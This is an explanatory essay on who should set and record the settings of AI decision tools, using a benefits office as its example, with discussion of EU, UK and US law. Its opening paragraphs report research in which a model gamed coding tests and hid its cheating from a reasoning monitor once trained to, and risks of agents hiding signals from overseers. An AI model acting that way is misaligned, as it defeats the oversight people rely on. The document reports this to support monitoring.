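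A model's written reasoning can still help expose misbehaviour when it mentions something suspicious. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat, and a second model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the first model not to write such thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A supplier that trains its model to produce tidy-looking reasoning may therefore remove the evidence of misbehaviour without stopping it.

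Efficiency creates a similar danger even when nobody is trying to hide anything. If a model that writes 100 tokens a second could replace 3,000 tokens of reasoning with 1,000 tokens of shorthand that people can't read, each step would be 20 seconds faster, and an agent that takes 200 steps a day would save over an hour. A supplier that rewards the model only for short reasoning and correct results does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that further training and new designs that reason without words could make it impossible to monitor models by reading their reasoning, and urged developers to consider this before adopting either.

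The problem grows when agents write mainly to each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, lists several ways oversight could fail. Messages between agents could gradually become unintelligible to people, agents could hide signals in ordinary-looking text, and the volume of messages could overwhelm supervisors before they can intervene. The report is a framework for thinking about these failures and doesn't establish how common they are. It also warns that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last.

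An organisation's options here depend on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and systems on the open internet with no central authority. If both agents belong to the benefits office, it can require them to exchange messages in plain language and accept the extra seconds. If its agent requests records from the tax authority's agent, the two bodies have to agree on a readable format and on who keeps the messages. If the other agent is an unknown one on the internet, the office can control only its own side, for example by rejecting anything but a fixed form with named fields.

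The office should also keep a log, independent of the agent's own account, of the files the agent opens, the commands it runs and the data it sends. This log remains useful even if the agent's reasoning is missing, unreadable or misleading. Anthropic is testing an option that returns short progress notes between an agent's actions and leaves out the rest of the reasoning. A note such as "editing the payment date" may be enough for a developer to decide whether to look closer, provided the log shows which file the agent changed.

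## Who should decide, and what the law says about it

Several groups could claim the right to set the benefits office's threshold. The supplier's engineers chose 70 and know how the score behaves. The fraud manager would prefer 65, the reviewers know how many files they can read in a day, and claimants wait for their money whenever the tool flags a valid claim. The parliament that passed the benefits law may also expect a say. Before agencies used software for this work, the official who handled the claim held much of this authority.

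### How discretion moved to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies gradually removed that official. At one agency, which paid student grants, officials originally decided case by case who was poor enough for a grant and how large it should be. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

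The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But a computer could take over a step only if the steps before it produced standard information, so the agency kept turning judgements into fixed categories. By the early 1980s an officer could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

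The other agency collected traffic fines. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a fine, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then the government moved these offences out of criminal law. Cameras recorded the speed, computers sent out a fixed fine, and a missing sign no longer reduced it.

Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. System designers, legal staff and IT experts still had to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions for a computer. Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the successors of the old officials, because their choices now shape what people receive. The designers of the student grant system built one reading of the travel expense rules into the software, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. A misreading in the software affects everyone the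 rule covers, not just the cases handled by one official.

The change had benefits, since the software could not take into account, as an official could, whether someone had come by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. They limit their argument to agencies that handle thousands of routine cases under detailed rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. They were also writing about software that follows rules written by people. The benefits office's tool learned its rules from examples, so its designers may be unable to state the rule they are responsible for.

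Dutch ministers and politicians approved the laws and budgets behind both systems, but they never explicitly debated whether the transformation was desirable. An organisation that wants to hold that debate has to decide first who should take part.

### What the supplier and the buyer each know

A supplier sees far more cases than any of its customers. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 50,000. The benefits office, with 10,000 claims a month, would see it about once every five months and might take it for an accident. A supplier with fifty such customers would see it about ten times a month. The supplier also knows what its engineers tried and rejected, and it can give a workable default to small offices that have nobody able to choose one. EU law relies on this knowledge. Under *Recital 73* of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya,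 the provider should identify suitable measures for human oversight before it sells the system. Where appropriate, these include built-in limits that the system cannot override.

But a supplier can know how its tool works without knowing how long an honest claimant can wait for rent money. Its default setting also has to serve customers with different purposes, as Amazon's 80 percent threshold did for holiday photos and police searches. The supplier also has its own interests, such as cheaper computing and fewer complaints from the managers who renew the contract. Claimants don't choose the supplier and can't switch to another.

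The adopting organisation knows what it wants the tool for and has to answer for the results. It may also be the only party that sees how several tools work together. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital with four systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and a second uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses. A third uses the estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward, and passes its own results to a fourth, which helps allocate beds. If the first supplier recalibrates its model and makes it more accurate for elderly patients, the alarm system may perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. Each supplier could defend its own product, and only the hospital could notice the combined effect.

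An organisation that adopts an AI system can still choose badly. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied often lacked staff who could interpret a supplier's answers, and a benefits manager may count overpayments but ignore the late fees claimants incur. These are reasons to help the organisation and check its work. Handing the decision back to the supplier would not make claimants' costs any more visible.

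### Front-line staff and equal treatment

When front-line staff have no discretion, an organisation can miss facts that matter to a case. With the Dutch traffic fines, a prosecutor who heard about a missing sign could take it into account, but the software had no field for it. A reviewer in the benefits office similarly hears about back pay, a sick child or a payslip with someone else's name on it. *Digital discretion*, a review of research on technology and front-line officials, suggests that moving discretion into digital systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones, which fits both Dutch cases.

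The student grants show the opposite danger, that officials who can use their own judgement may act on their prejudices. Even fair-minded reviewers would treat people unequally if each set their own threshold. In the benefits office, 700 claims a month score from 65 to 84. If half the reviewers stopped claims at 65 and the other half at 85, whether these claimants were paid at once or made to wait would depend on which reviewer handled their claim.

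The office can avoid this by giving reviewers authority over individual claims and keeping the threshold the same for everyone. A reviewer can clear a claim that scores 90, giving reasons, but can't decide that all claims under 90 are safe. Reviewers should still have a regular way to report patterns, such as the tool repeatedly flagging people with three part-time jobs, since they will be the first to notice them.

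### Affected people and the public

Claimants have a strong moral case for a say in these decisions because false alarms harm them, and other taxpayers bear much of the cost of missed errors. Bovens and Zouridis propose several ways to involve claimants. Agencies could set up panels of customers to review how the system treats people. A hardship clause would let officials depart from the rules when the result is plainly unjust, and a charter could guarantee that a staff member will look at anyone's situation on request. Agencies would also publish the decision trees, so that people could check the software's reading of the law and challenge it in court.

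Publishing everything would help some people cheat, as with the benefits office's threshold. Participation also takes time that many claimants don't have, so a panel may hear mostly from people who are retired, well organised or angry. And public procedures can become very slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of the US limit for fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

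An office can reduce these problems by asking the public about the value judgement and leaving the technical settings to staff. Few claimants have a view on whether the threshold should be 65 or 70, but most could say whether it is acceptable to delay 19 honest people to find one more serious error. The office could put that question to thirty randomly chosen claimants and taxpayers, pay them for an afternoon, and publish their answer along with its decision. Thirty people can't speak for everybody, but the office would at least have to explain any decision that departed from their view.

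### What a legislator can fix

A legislator can force a large supplier to disclose information that a small office could never obtain by asking. It can also protect people who are unpopular or few in number, whom a local manager or a panel might overlook. Bovens and Zouridis regard translating laws into software as a form of legislation, and therefore want parliament to be able to check and correct how agencies do it. They suggest a review before new rules take effect, to show which policy choices the software will involve. Because members of parliament seldom have the expertise, an audit office or a separate supervisor could inspect the systems regularly for them.

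Legislators are badly placed to choose the settings. A law that fixed one threshold for the Epic sepsis model would have protected patients much better in some health systems than in others. Legislators do better to set requirements that apply whatever the threshold, such as a right to have a person review the decision or a duty to test how many valid claims the tool stops.

### Reasons in public and settings that staff can see

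Mulligan and Bamberger propose two kinds of remedy for public bodies that buy systems without noticing the policy choices built into them. The first is procedural. When a design choice sets policy, the agency should decide it with technical advice, give reasons, and make the choice visible to the public. Because few agencies can employ enough experts of their own, they recommend a central pool that agencies can consult. As The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* explains, they also want agencies to publish impact assessments. These would require an agency to identify and explain its policy choices, but would not dictate the outcome.

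To involve the public, Mulligan and Bamberger suggest prototypes and simulations. The dispute over whether COMPAS was fair was partly about which mathematical definition of fairness to use, a subject most people would avoid. With an interactive tool, such as Google's What-if Tool, people could try each definition and see who would be treated differently. Public sessions like this need staff and money. In March 2025 the US government closed 18F, its in-house team of technologists and one of the article's models for shared expertise.

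Their second remedy is contestable design, which means building a system so that its users can see, question and influence the value judgements in it while they work. This goes further than an explanation, which typically gives users one fixed message about a result. Users of a contestable system can explore the model's logic, record disagreement and in some cases change a setting. Mulligan and Bamberger describe three parts of contestable design.

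The system should first expose its built-in values. HunchLab, a product that predicts where crime will occur, let each community decide how serious each type of crime was, such as how much more it mattered to prevent a murder than a burglary. The community could also set how much it expected patrols to deter each type, since police on the street prevent few crimes indoors. A supplier could have hidden both judgements in the model. Mulligan and Bamberger would replace defaults for settings like these with a required choice during installation.

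The design should also keep people involved. To counter automation bias, the system could occasionally return tasks to staff and show a confidence level for each result. The third aim is to keep disputed values open to change. If lawmakers or courts may later adopt a different idea of fairness, engineers should build the software so that the current one can be replaced.

The benefits office could apply this by leaving the threshold blank until a manager enters a number, and by showing the manager how many claims each value would stop. Reviewers could see the threshold on screen and have a button to report that it seems wrong. They should not each be able to change it, or the outcome for the 700 claimants with middling scores would again depend on which reviewer they happened to get. A hurried manager may still fill the blank field by copying the example in the manual. Mulligan and Bamberger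 draw on studies of particular displays and tasks, and present their design principles as the start of a research agenda. They haven't shown that a benefits office with a contestable tool would make better decisions.

### What the EU AI Act lets a buyer see

The AI Act entered into force in 2024 and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include tools that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The benefits office's tool would therefore normally count. These duties don't apply yet, and in 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to fixed dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Transitional rules may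 treat systems already in use differently, so an office with an old tool would need to check which date applies to it.

Article 14(3) distinguishes human oversight measures that the provider builds into the system from those it leaves to the deployer, here the office. The provider therefore makes the first decisions. It might build a button that stops all payments, and specify that a person must open every flagged claim. The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the office to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office remains free to organise its own staff and resources for this purpose, so it would choose the reviewers and how many minutes they get for each claim. Article 26 does not prevent it from adding its own checks.

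Article 26 also requires the office, as the deployer, to suspend use of the tool and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. The office must tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and tell workers before they become subject to one. Article 26 gives neither group a say in the system's settings.

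To judge those settings, the office would want to know why the supplier chose them. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the supplier to explain much of this in its technical documentation, including the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, and how much the different parameters matter. Under point 2(b), the supplier must also document "the decisions about any possible trade-off made" in the technical solutions it adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

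That last phrase is narrower than it may seem. If the supplier made the model less accurate so that reviewers could understand it, the trade-off belongs in the file, because the Act sets requirements for both accuracy and understandability. If the supplier chose the three-second limit to save on computing, it could argue that the choice was unrelated to those requirements. It might still have to record the limit as a key design choice, though whether the limit counts as "key" is also open to argument.

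The office will not normally see this file. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the supplier must keep it available to national authorities for ten years, and the article doesn't mention deployers. The office gets the instructions for use instead. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists their minimum contents, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. The list doesn't include trade-off decisions or the reasons behind a design. On a plain reading, the two documents would divide the benefits office's settings roughly as follows.

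| Setting | Supplier's file, available to authorities | Instructions, available to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 70 | Why the supplier chose it, if it was a key design choice | Tested accuracy, and how to interpret the score |
| Three-second limit | Why the supplier chose it, with the same condition | That missing records can make scores less accurate |
| Score and coloured bar | Any trade-off between a clear display and another legal requirement | What the system can show to explain a score |
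| Human review | The supplier's assessment of which measures are necessary | The measures themselves |

Article 13 requires the instructions to state known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A supplier that knows its tool scores claims without tax records that arrive late should therefore have to tell buyers so, though it may keep its reasons for the time limit private.

None of these provisions stops a supplier from sharing more. An office can ask in its tender for the parts of the file that explain the default settings, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The supplier can't easily object that the work would cost too much, because the Act already requires it to write those parts.

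### When changing a setting makes the buyer responsible

The law gives the buyer access to the technical documentation in one situation. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system, puts its own name on it, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. The original supplier must then hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, report known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. Trade secrets remain protected, and a supplier can avoid the duty to cooperate by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

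A buyer therefore gains a right to the documentation by taking on the supplier's legal duties, which few benefits offices would want. An office that only wants to set its own threshold needs to know whether changing it could count as a substantial modification.

Schnurr discusses a nearly identical case. A retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks job applicants, and its personnel department uses the supplier's controls to adjust the weights in the score and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The department changes no code and adds no data, but the risks to applicants may shift. Schnurr presents it as ambiguous whether this is a substantial change. The case is much clearer if the department also uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Those changes would probably be substantial unless the supplier's original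 assessment anticipated them.

Much therefore depends on the scope of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Schnurr points out that suppliers can choose strategically how broadly to define this scope. If the benefits office's supplier assessed the tool at every threshold from 60 to 90, the office could move from 70 to 65 with little worry. If it assessed only 70, the office might have to commission a new assessment or risk becoming the provider. A narrow assessment could therefore let a supplier keep control of a setting that looks adjustable on the screen. Before signing, the office should ask what range of each setting the assessment covers and have that range written into the contract.

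Organisations that subscribe to general-purpose assistants have a related problem. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees an assistant, and personnel staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates while ranking them by hand. It is unclear whether this gives the assistant a high-risk purpose and makes the company its provider. Schnurr warns that a strict reading could turn many ordinary users into providers. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer. The warning is still reasonable, because a general-purpose assistant usually has no original assessment to measure a change against. The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on these questions. In the meantime, a company can reduce its risk by telling personnel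 staff which uses it allows.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to automated decisions, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests.

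In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) largely stopped suppliers of scores from avoiding this rule by saying, as they long could, that they only calculated a number and their customers decided. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked for information about the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

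The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would lack the details to explain the score and SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision.

The judgment matters to an organisation whose staff approve scores out of habit. If the benefits office's reviewers upheld nearly every flag, a claimant could argue that the score had decided the case before the reviewer signed. That argument would be much weaker if reviewers read the files and cleared four flags in five, as careful ones would. It is less certain whether a nine-day wait alone would affect a claimant significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Claimants would probably have to complain to the office rather than its supplier, because the supplier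 would usually process claims on the office's behalf, whereas SCHUFA scored people as its own business.

A second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) of February 2025, deals with what people can find out about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check suggested that she could not afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough. Telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different might be adequate.

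The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then balances the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. For the benefits office, this supports a letter that says, for example, that the claim would not have been flagged if the declared income had matched the payslips. The office should also get the information it needs for such letters from its supplier before the first claimant asks. The ruling concerns automated decisions as the GDPR defines them, so an office whose reviewers actually make the decisions may have fewer obligations under this particular rule.

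### Federal rules in the United States

US law has no close equivalent of the AI Act. The White House budget office directs federal agencies through memoranda, which a later administration can replace without Congress's approval. According to Caputo, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and called 445 of them, about one in eight, "high-impact".

Memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, told agencies to adopt AI faster and to follow minimum practices for high-impact uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. The agency thus makes the decision and one named official is answerable for exceptions, but the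 agency also judges which of its own uses are high-impact.

Its companion on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to guard against dependence on a single supplier and to prevent suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Because these rules apply to federal agencies and their contracts, they would not have helped Wisconsin's courts, and they don't bind the cities in the procurement study.

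From January 2025, the United States went further than the EU in showing a supplier's choices to the people who use its product. A federal rule on certified health record software, known as HTI-1, required suppliers to show users the "source attributes" of predictive tools, such as a tool's purpose, the data behind it and how well it had performed in tests. A doctor could look up information that under the AI Act might reach only the hospital's management, or only the authorities. In December 2025 the health department proposed to drop the requirement as part of a wider reduction of its rules for such software. The proposal alone does not repeal the requirement, so a hospital should check whether a final rule has taken effect before relying on the requirement or giving it up.

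Caputo argues for new administrative law instead of fewer rules. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use in a decision, and a sufficiently important change to a model would require a new procedure, much as a change to a regulation does. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. This would shift much of the detailed checking to auditors, who could reuse one evaluation across many decisions, and might avoid another three-year dispute over one number. The proposal is not law, and courts would have to trust AI auditing standards that are still developing.

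### Dividing the decisions in the benefits office

The law leaves the benefits office considerable freedom to choose who decides what. A sensible division lets the people with the best information make proposals and gives each decision to someone who answers for its results. Caputo notes that outsiders can't hold government to account unless they can identify the person or body responsible. The office should therefore name one decision-maker for each choice. A committee can advise, but if several people share a decision, each can later say the others were responsible.

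The same person should set the threshold and the reviewing hours, since they are one decision. The supplier can propose settings and should decide purely technical matters, such as how the software stores its files, but it should not decide alone on anything that changes who gets paid. Someone other than the person who made the choice needs to hear objections to it, so in a small office where the director decides nearly everything, objections should go to an outside auditor or ombudsman.

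The office could adopt the division below. "Director" means the head of the office, who answers to the minister and the public.

| Choice | Who proposes | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for flagging claims | Fraud manager, with the supplier's test results | Director | Reviewers, finance manager, claimants' panel | Claimants' groups and the auditor, to the ministry |
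| Reviewing hours and minutes per claim | Head of the review team | Director, together with the threshold | Finance manager, staff representatives | Reviewers, to the auditor |
| Which claims the office pays unseen | Fraud manager | Ministry, within the benefits law | Director, claimants' panel, data protection officer | Any claimant or taxpayer, through parliament or the courts |
| How long the tool waits for tax records | Supplier | Operations manager | Tax authority, reviewers | Reviewers, to the director |
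| What the reviewer sees | Reviewers and supplier | Head of the review team | Staff who use screen readers, data protection officer | Any reviewer, to the director |
| Outcome of a flagged claim | The tool flags it, without recommending an outcome | Reviewer | The claimant, before any refusal | The claimant, to an appeals officer who did not handle the claim |
| What the letter to the claimant explains | Legal staff | Director | Claimants' panel, supplier | The claimant, to the data protection authority |
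| Which agent actions need a person's approval | Head of software development | Operations manager | Developers, security staff | Any developer, to the auditor |

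## Recording the decision and checking it after updates

Two years after choosing a threshold, the director of the benefits office may have left, and the supplier may have replaced the model that produces the scores. A written trade-off record preserves the director's reasoning for a successor. It lists the choice, the alternatives, the reasons, the owner and the date of review.

Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, propose three steps for reaching and recording such a decision. A team looks for conflicts between its aims at the start of a project, weighs the aims against each other in context, and documents the decision and the reasons for it. The method is for developers, who often settle these conflicts by personal preference, but a buyer can take the same steps before signing a contract. Sanderson and colleagues don't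 report trying the method on a real system.

### Five ways to weigh competing aims

For the weighing, Sanderson and colleagues compare five approaches and conclude that none suits every organisation.

The simplest method is to put one aim above the rest. An office might decide that catching errors matters most and pick whichever setting catches the most. This takes almost no effort, and it is enough when a law already sets the priority. But it rules out compromise, and a team can use it to choose the cheapest option without examining the harm.

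A risk assessment starts from a specific failure the organisation wants to prevent. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to keep impostors out of customers' accounts. Adding face images to the login check makes it more accurate but intrudes on customers' privacy, so the bank adds security measures to protect the images. Risk assessment ties the discussion to a real danger, but it relies on estimates of how likely and how harmful the failure is, and it can't determine whether the extra security is enough to justify collecting the images.

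Engineers can also draw a diagram that links each possible design to its effects. In an example of a similar login check, a neural network adds 5 percent to accuracy but is harder to explain than an older type of model. Using face images as well as speech adds 10 percent but requires more personal data. Two models and two data options give four designs, which the bank can compare before it builds any of them. The bank still has to choose between them, and the diagram becomes hard to read as the options multiply.

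A ranking does produce a choice, by giving each option a single score. Every option gets a sub-score *s* between 0 and 1 for each aim, every aim gets a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1. With two aims, the total is

*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂.

Suppose the benefits office ranks its three thresholds by errors found and honest claimants delayed, using the figures for 120 reviewing hours a month. On each measure, the worst threshold scores 0 and the best scores 1. With equal weights, the threshold of 85 scores 0.88 overall, 70 scores 0.65 and 65 scores 0. The lead for 85 depends on including 65, which finds the fewest errors and delays the most people. Without 65, the other two tie at 0.50, because the three extra errors found at 70 now count as much as the 460 extra claimants delayed. An office that uses a ranking should try other weights and scales before trusting it.

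Principlism, an approach from medical ethics, sets six conditions for putting one aim above another:

1. There is a stronger justification for the aim that comes first.
2. The decision has a realistic chance of achieving that aim.
3. No morally preferable alternative exists.
4. The decision infringes the other aim as little as possible.
5. It keeps the resulting harm to a minimum.
6. It treats the people affected impartially.

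These six conditions make good headings for a discussion because each covers something a hurried team might skip. They can't settle a disagreement about what counts as a strong justification. A manager who wants the greatest total benefit may stop more claims than one who wants to protect the worst-off claimant, and both could defend their choice under all six.

### What NIST and the ICO ask for

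*AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that an organisation may have to choose between, for example, a more accurate model and one that people can understand. Analysis can show how large the conflict is, but the choice depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should make it transparently and in a way that is "appropriately justifiable". The chapter also calls for human judgement in choosing measures and their threshold values. It doesn't specify who should approve the choice or what to record about it.

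Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is more demanding. According to its *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, an organisation that uses AI on personal data should identify the trade-offs when it designs or buys the system, and look for technical ways to reduce them. It should have clear criteria, lines of accountability and an independent approval process. It should document its method, its reasons for adopting or rejecting technical options, and the reasons for its final decision, all to a standard that would satisfy an auditor. It should also review the trade-offs regularly, taking account of the views of people whose data it uses, and be ready to halt the system if no lawful balance is possible.

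The ICO also expects buyers to evaluate a product's trade-offs independently before purchasing it, and to choose a different product if they can't assess whether it would comply with data protection law. It gives the example of a tool that scores job applicants well but needs a lot of information about each one. An employer that can't justify collecting so much should either ask the supplier to change the tool or choose a different one.

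Both documents may soon change. NIST is revising its framework, and the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The ICO's chapter dates from March 2023, before the UK amended its data protection law in 2025. The ICO now plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Linkomies reports in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*. Neither document binds the benefits office, which is in the EU, but the ICO's list is detailed enough to use as a template.

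### A record for the threshold

In the entry below, the director has consulted thirty claimants and taxpayers, and the office has 120 reviewing hours a month.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 1 March, flag claims that score 85 or more, instead of the supplier's default of 70. The aim is to stop about 300 claims a month and review each for about 24 minutes. |
| Options compared | 85: 105 errors found, 190 honest claimants delayed, 24 minutes per claim. 70: 108 found, 650 delayed, 9 minutes. 65: 96 found, 840 delayed, 7.2 minutes. |
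| Other options | 70 with 200 reviewing hours: 140 found, 650 delayed. The ministry refused the extra hours. Paying flagged claims first and checking them later: rejected, because claimants who had spent the money could fall into debt. |
| Quality of the figures | The tool's results come from one month of 10,000 thoroughly checked claims. The reviewers' detection rates are accurate to about nine percentage points, so the difference between 105 and 108 errors may be chance. |
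| Reasons | Moving from 85 to 70 would delay 460 more honest claimants to find three more errors, or about 153 for each error. The panel accepted at most 15. |
| Who gains | The 460 honest claimants a month who no longer wait nine days for their money. |
| Who loses | Taxpayers, by about 1,800 euros a month if the three-error difference is real. Forty claimants a month with errors that score from 70 to 84, whom the office will overpay and may later ask to repay. The 190 honest claimants who still wait, about 100 of whom have several jobs. |
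| Dissent | The fraud manager wanted 65, and expects more false claims once people notice that the office stops fewer. The director had no figures on this and asked for a report in six months. |
| Owner and approval | The director decided. The ministry's auditor checked the figures first and had no part in the choice. |
| Next review | 1 September |
| What reopens it sooner | Average review time falls below 20 minutes. Reviewers find fewer than 85 errors in each of two consecutive months. Reviewing hours reach 200. The supplier changes the model, a default or a data source. |

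The record includes the rejected options because one of them may become workable later. If the ministry granted 200 reviewing hours, a threshold of 70 would find 35 more errors than a threshold of 85 and delay 460 more honest people, or about 13 for each extra error. That ratio is within the panel's limit, so the director would have to decide again.

The breakdown of the 190 false alarms by type of claimant also matters. CSIRO, the Australian science agency where most of Sanderson's team work, advises designers to weigh accuracy within sub-groups as well as overall. If people with several jobs make up a small share of claimants but half of the false alarms, the office could ask the supplier whether the tool handles multiple payslips badly. Fixing that fault might reduce delays without letting more errors through.

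### How a decision comes undone

An update from the supplier can undo the director's decision even if the office leaves the threshold at 85. Suppose a new version gives slightly higher scores, so that 450 claims a month reach the threshold, up from 300. The settings page looks the same, but the average review falls from 24 minutes to 16. A supplier may also change a default directly, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026.

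Next, the mix of claims shifts. The ICO uses the term "concept drift" for what happens when the population changes or people adjust their behaviour to the system. If a large employer closes and its former staff piece together part-time work, the number of claimants with several jobs could double. That might add another 100 false alarms and bring the total to 550 flagged claims. Then two reviewers leave, the finance manager doesn't replace them, and the monthly hours drop from 120 to 90. Each claim now gets

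90 × 60 / 550 = 9.8 minutes,

which is close to the nine minutes that the director rejected along with the threshold of 70. Three people made reasonable decisions or none at all, and nobody touched the threshold.

For this reason, the record specifies the review time and the number of claims as well as the setting. A manager can read both from the log each month. But the log won't reveal a new kind of error that scores below 85, so the random checks of unflagged claims have to continue.

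### Contract terms and their costs

The office can limit what the supplier changes, though it can't control which customers apply. The ICO's *Governance and accountability in AI*, an audit toolkit, calls for documented procedures so that all parties can manage new versions of an AI system effectively. A contract can require the parties to follow such procedures.

| Term | What to write into the contract | Cost |
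|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Sixty days' written notice of any change to the model, defaults or data sources, with test results. Urgent security fixes can come sooner. | Improvements also arrive later. |
| Fixed version | The office keeps the version it tested until it accepts another, for up to 18 months. | The supplier has to maintain old versions and will probably charge for it. Known faults stay in use. |
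| Parallel running | Both versions are available for thirty days before a change. | Extra computing and staff time. |
| Access to logs | The office can export each claim's score, the version and settings that produced it, and any missing records. | Storage, and more personal data to protect. |
| Right to refuse a new default | The old value stays until the office accepts the new one in writing. | Somebody has to read every notice and answer it. |
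| Right to leave | If the supplier withdraws the tested version early, the office can end the contract without penalty and take its data. | A higher price, and the work of finding another tool. |

These protections can harm claimants if the office uses them carelessly. If an update would halve the 190 monthly false alarms, delaying it by two months would make 190 honest people wait unnecessarily. Keeping a fixed version carries the same risk for longer, as with the health care organisations that kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model after a better one came out. The office should therefore be able to accept an update early once it has tested it.

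A small customer of a large cloud service may get none of these terms. It can still ask for the version number in the log, which is easy for the supplier to provide and at least shows when something changed. The ICO also expects organisations to review outsourced systems regularly and to be able to modify them or switch supplier if they stop complying with the law.

### Testing the tool after an update

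When a new version arrives, the office should test it at the threshold it uses and at any it might return to. At 65, the old version flagged 160 of 200 known errors, a detection rate of 80 percent. Suppose the office tests the new version on 200 other known errors, perhaps from a neighbouring office that uses the same tool. Even if the update changed nothing, the result would vary by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a detection rate *p* and *n* errors, it is

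√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. Results within two standard errors of 80 percent, from about 74 to 86, are unremarkable.

If the new version detects 70 percent, the fall is about three and a half standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand tests. The office should refuse the update until the supplier explains the fall. If the new version detects 77 percent, the result is less conclusive. An unchanged tool would do that badly about one time in six, but the result is also compatible with a true rate of 72 percent, so it doesn't show that the update is safe.

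This calculation treats 80 percent as the old version's exact rate, but that figure is also an estimate from 200 errors. Allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates raises the standard error of the difference to about four points. The fall to 70 percent is still hard to explain by chance, though the evidence is weaker.

A larger test set helps, but halving the standard error takes four times as many known errors. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing a fall of three points, the office would need about 1,400 of them. It can't collect them from claims that the old version flagged, because the old version would then score 100 percent. It would have to check claims at random, and with errors in 2 percent of claims, it would need to check about 70,000. At 24 minutes each, this would take 28,000 hours.

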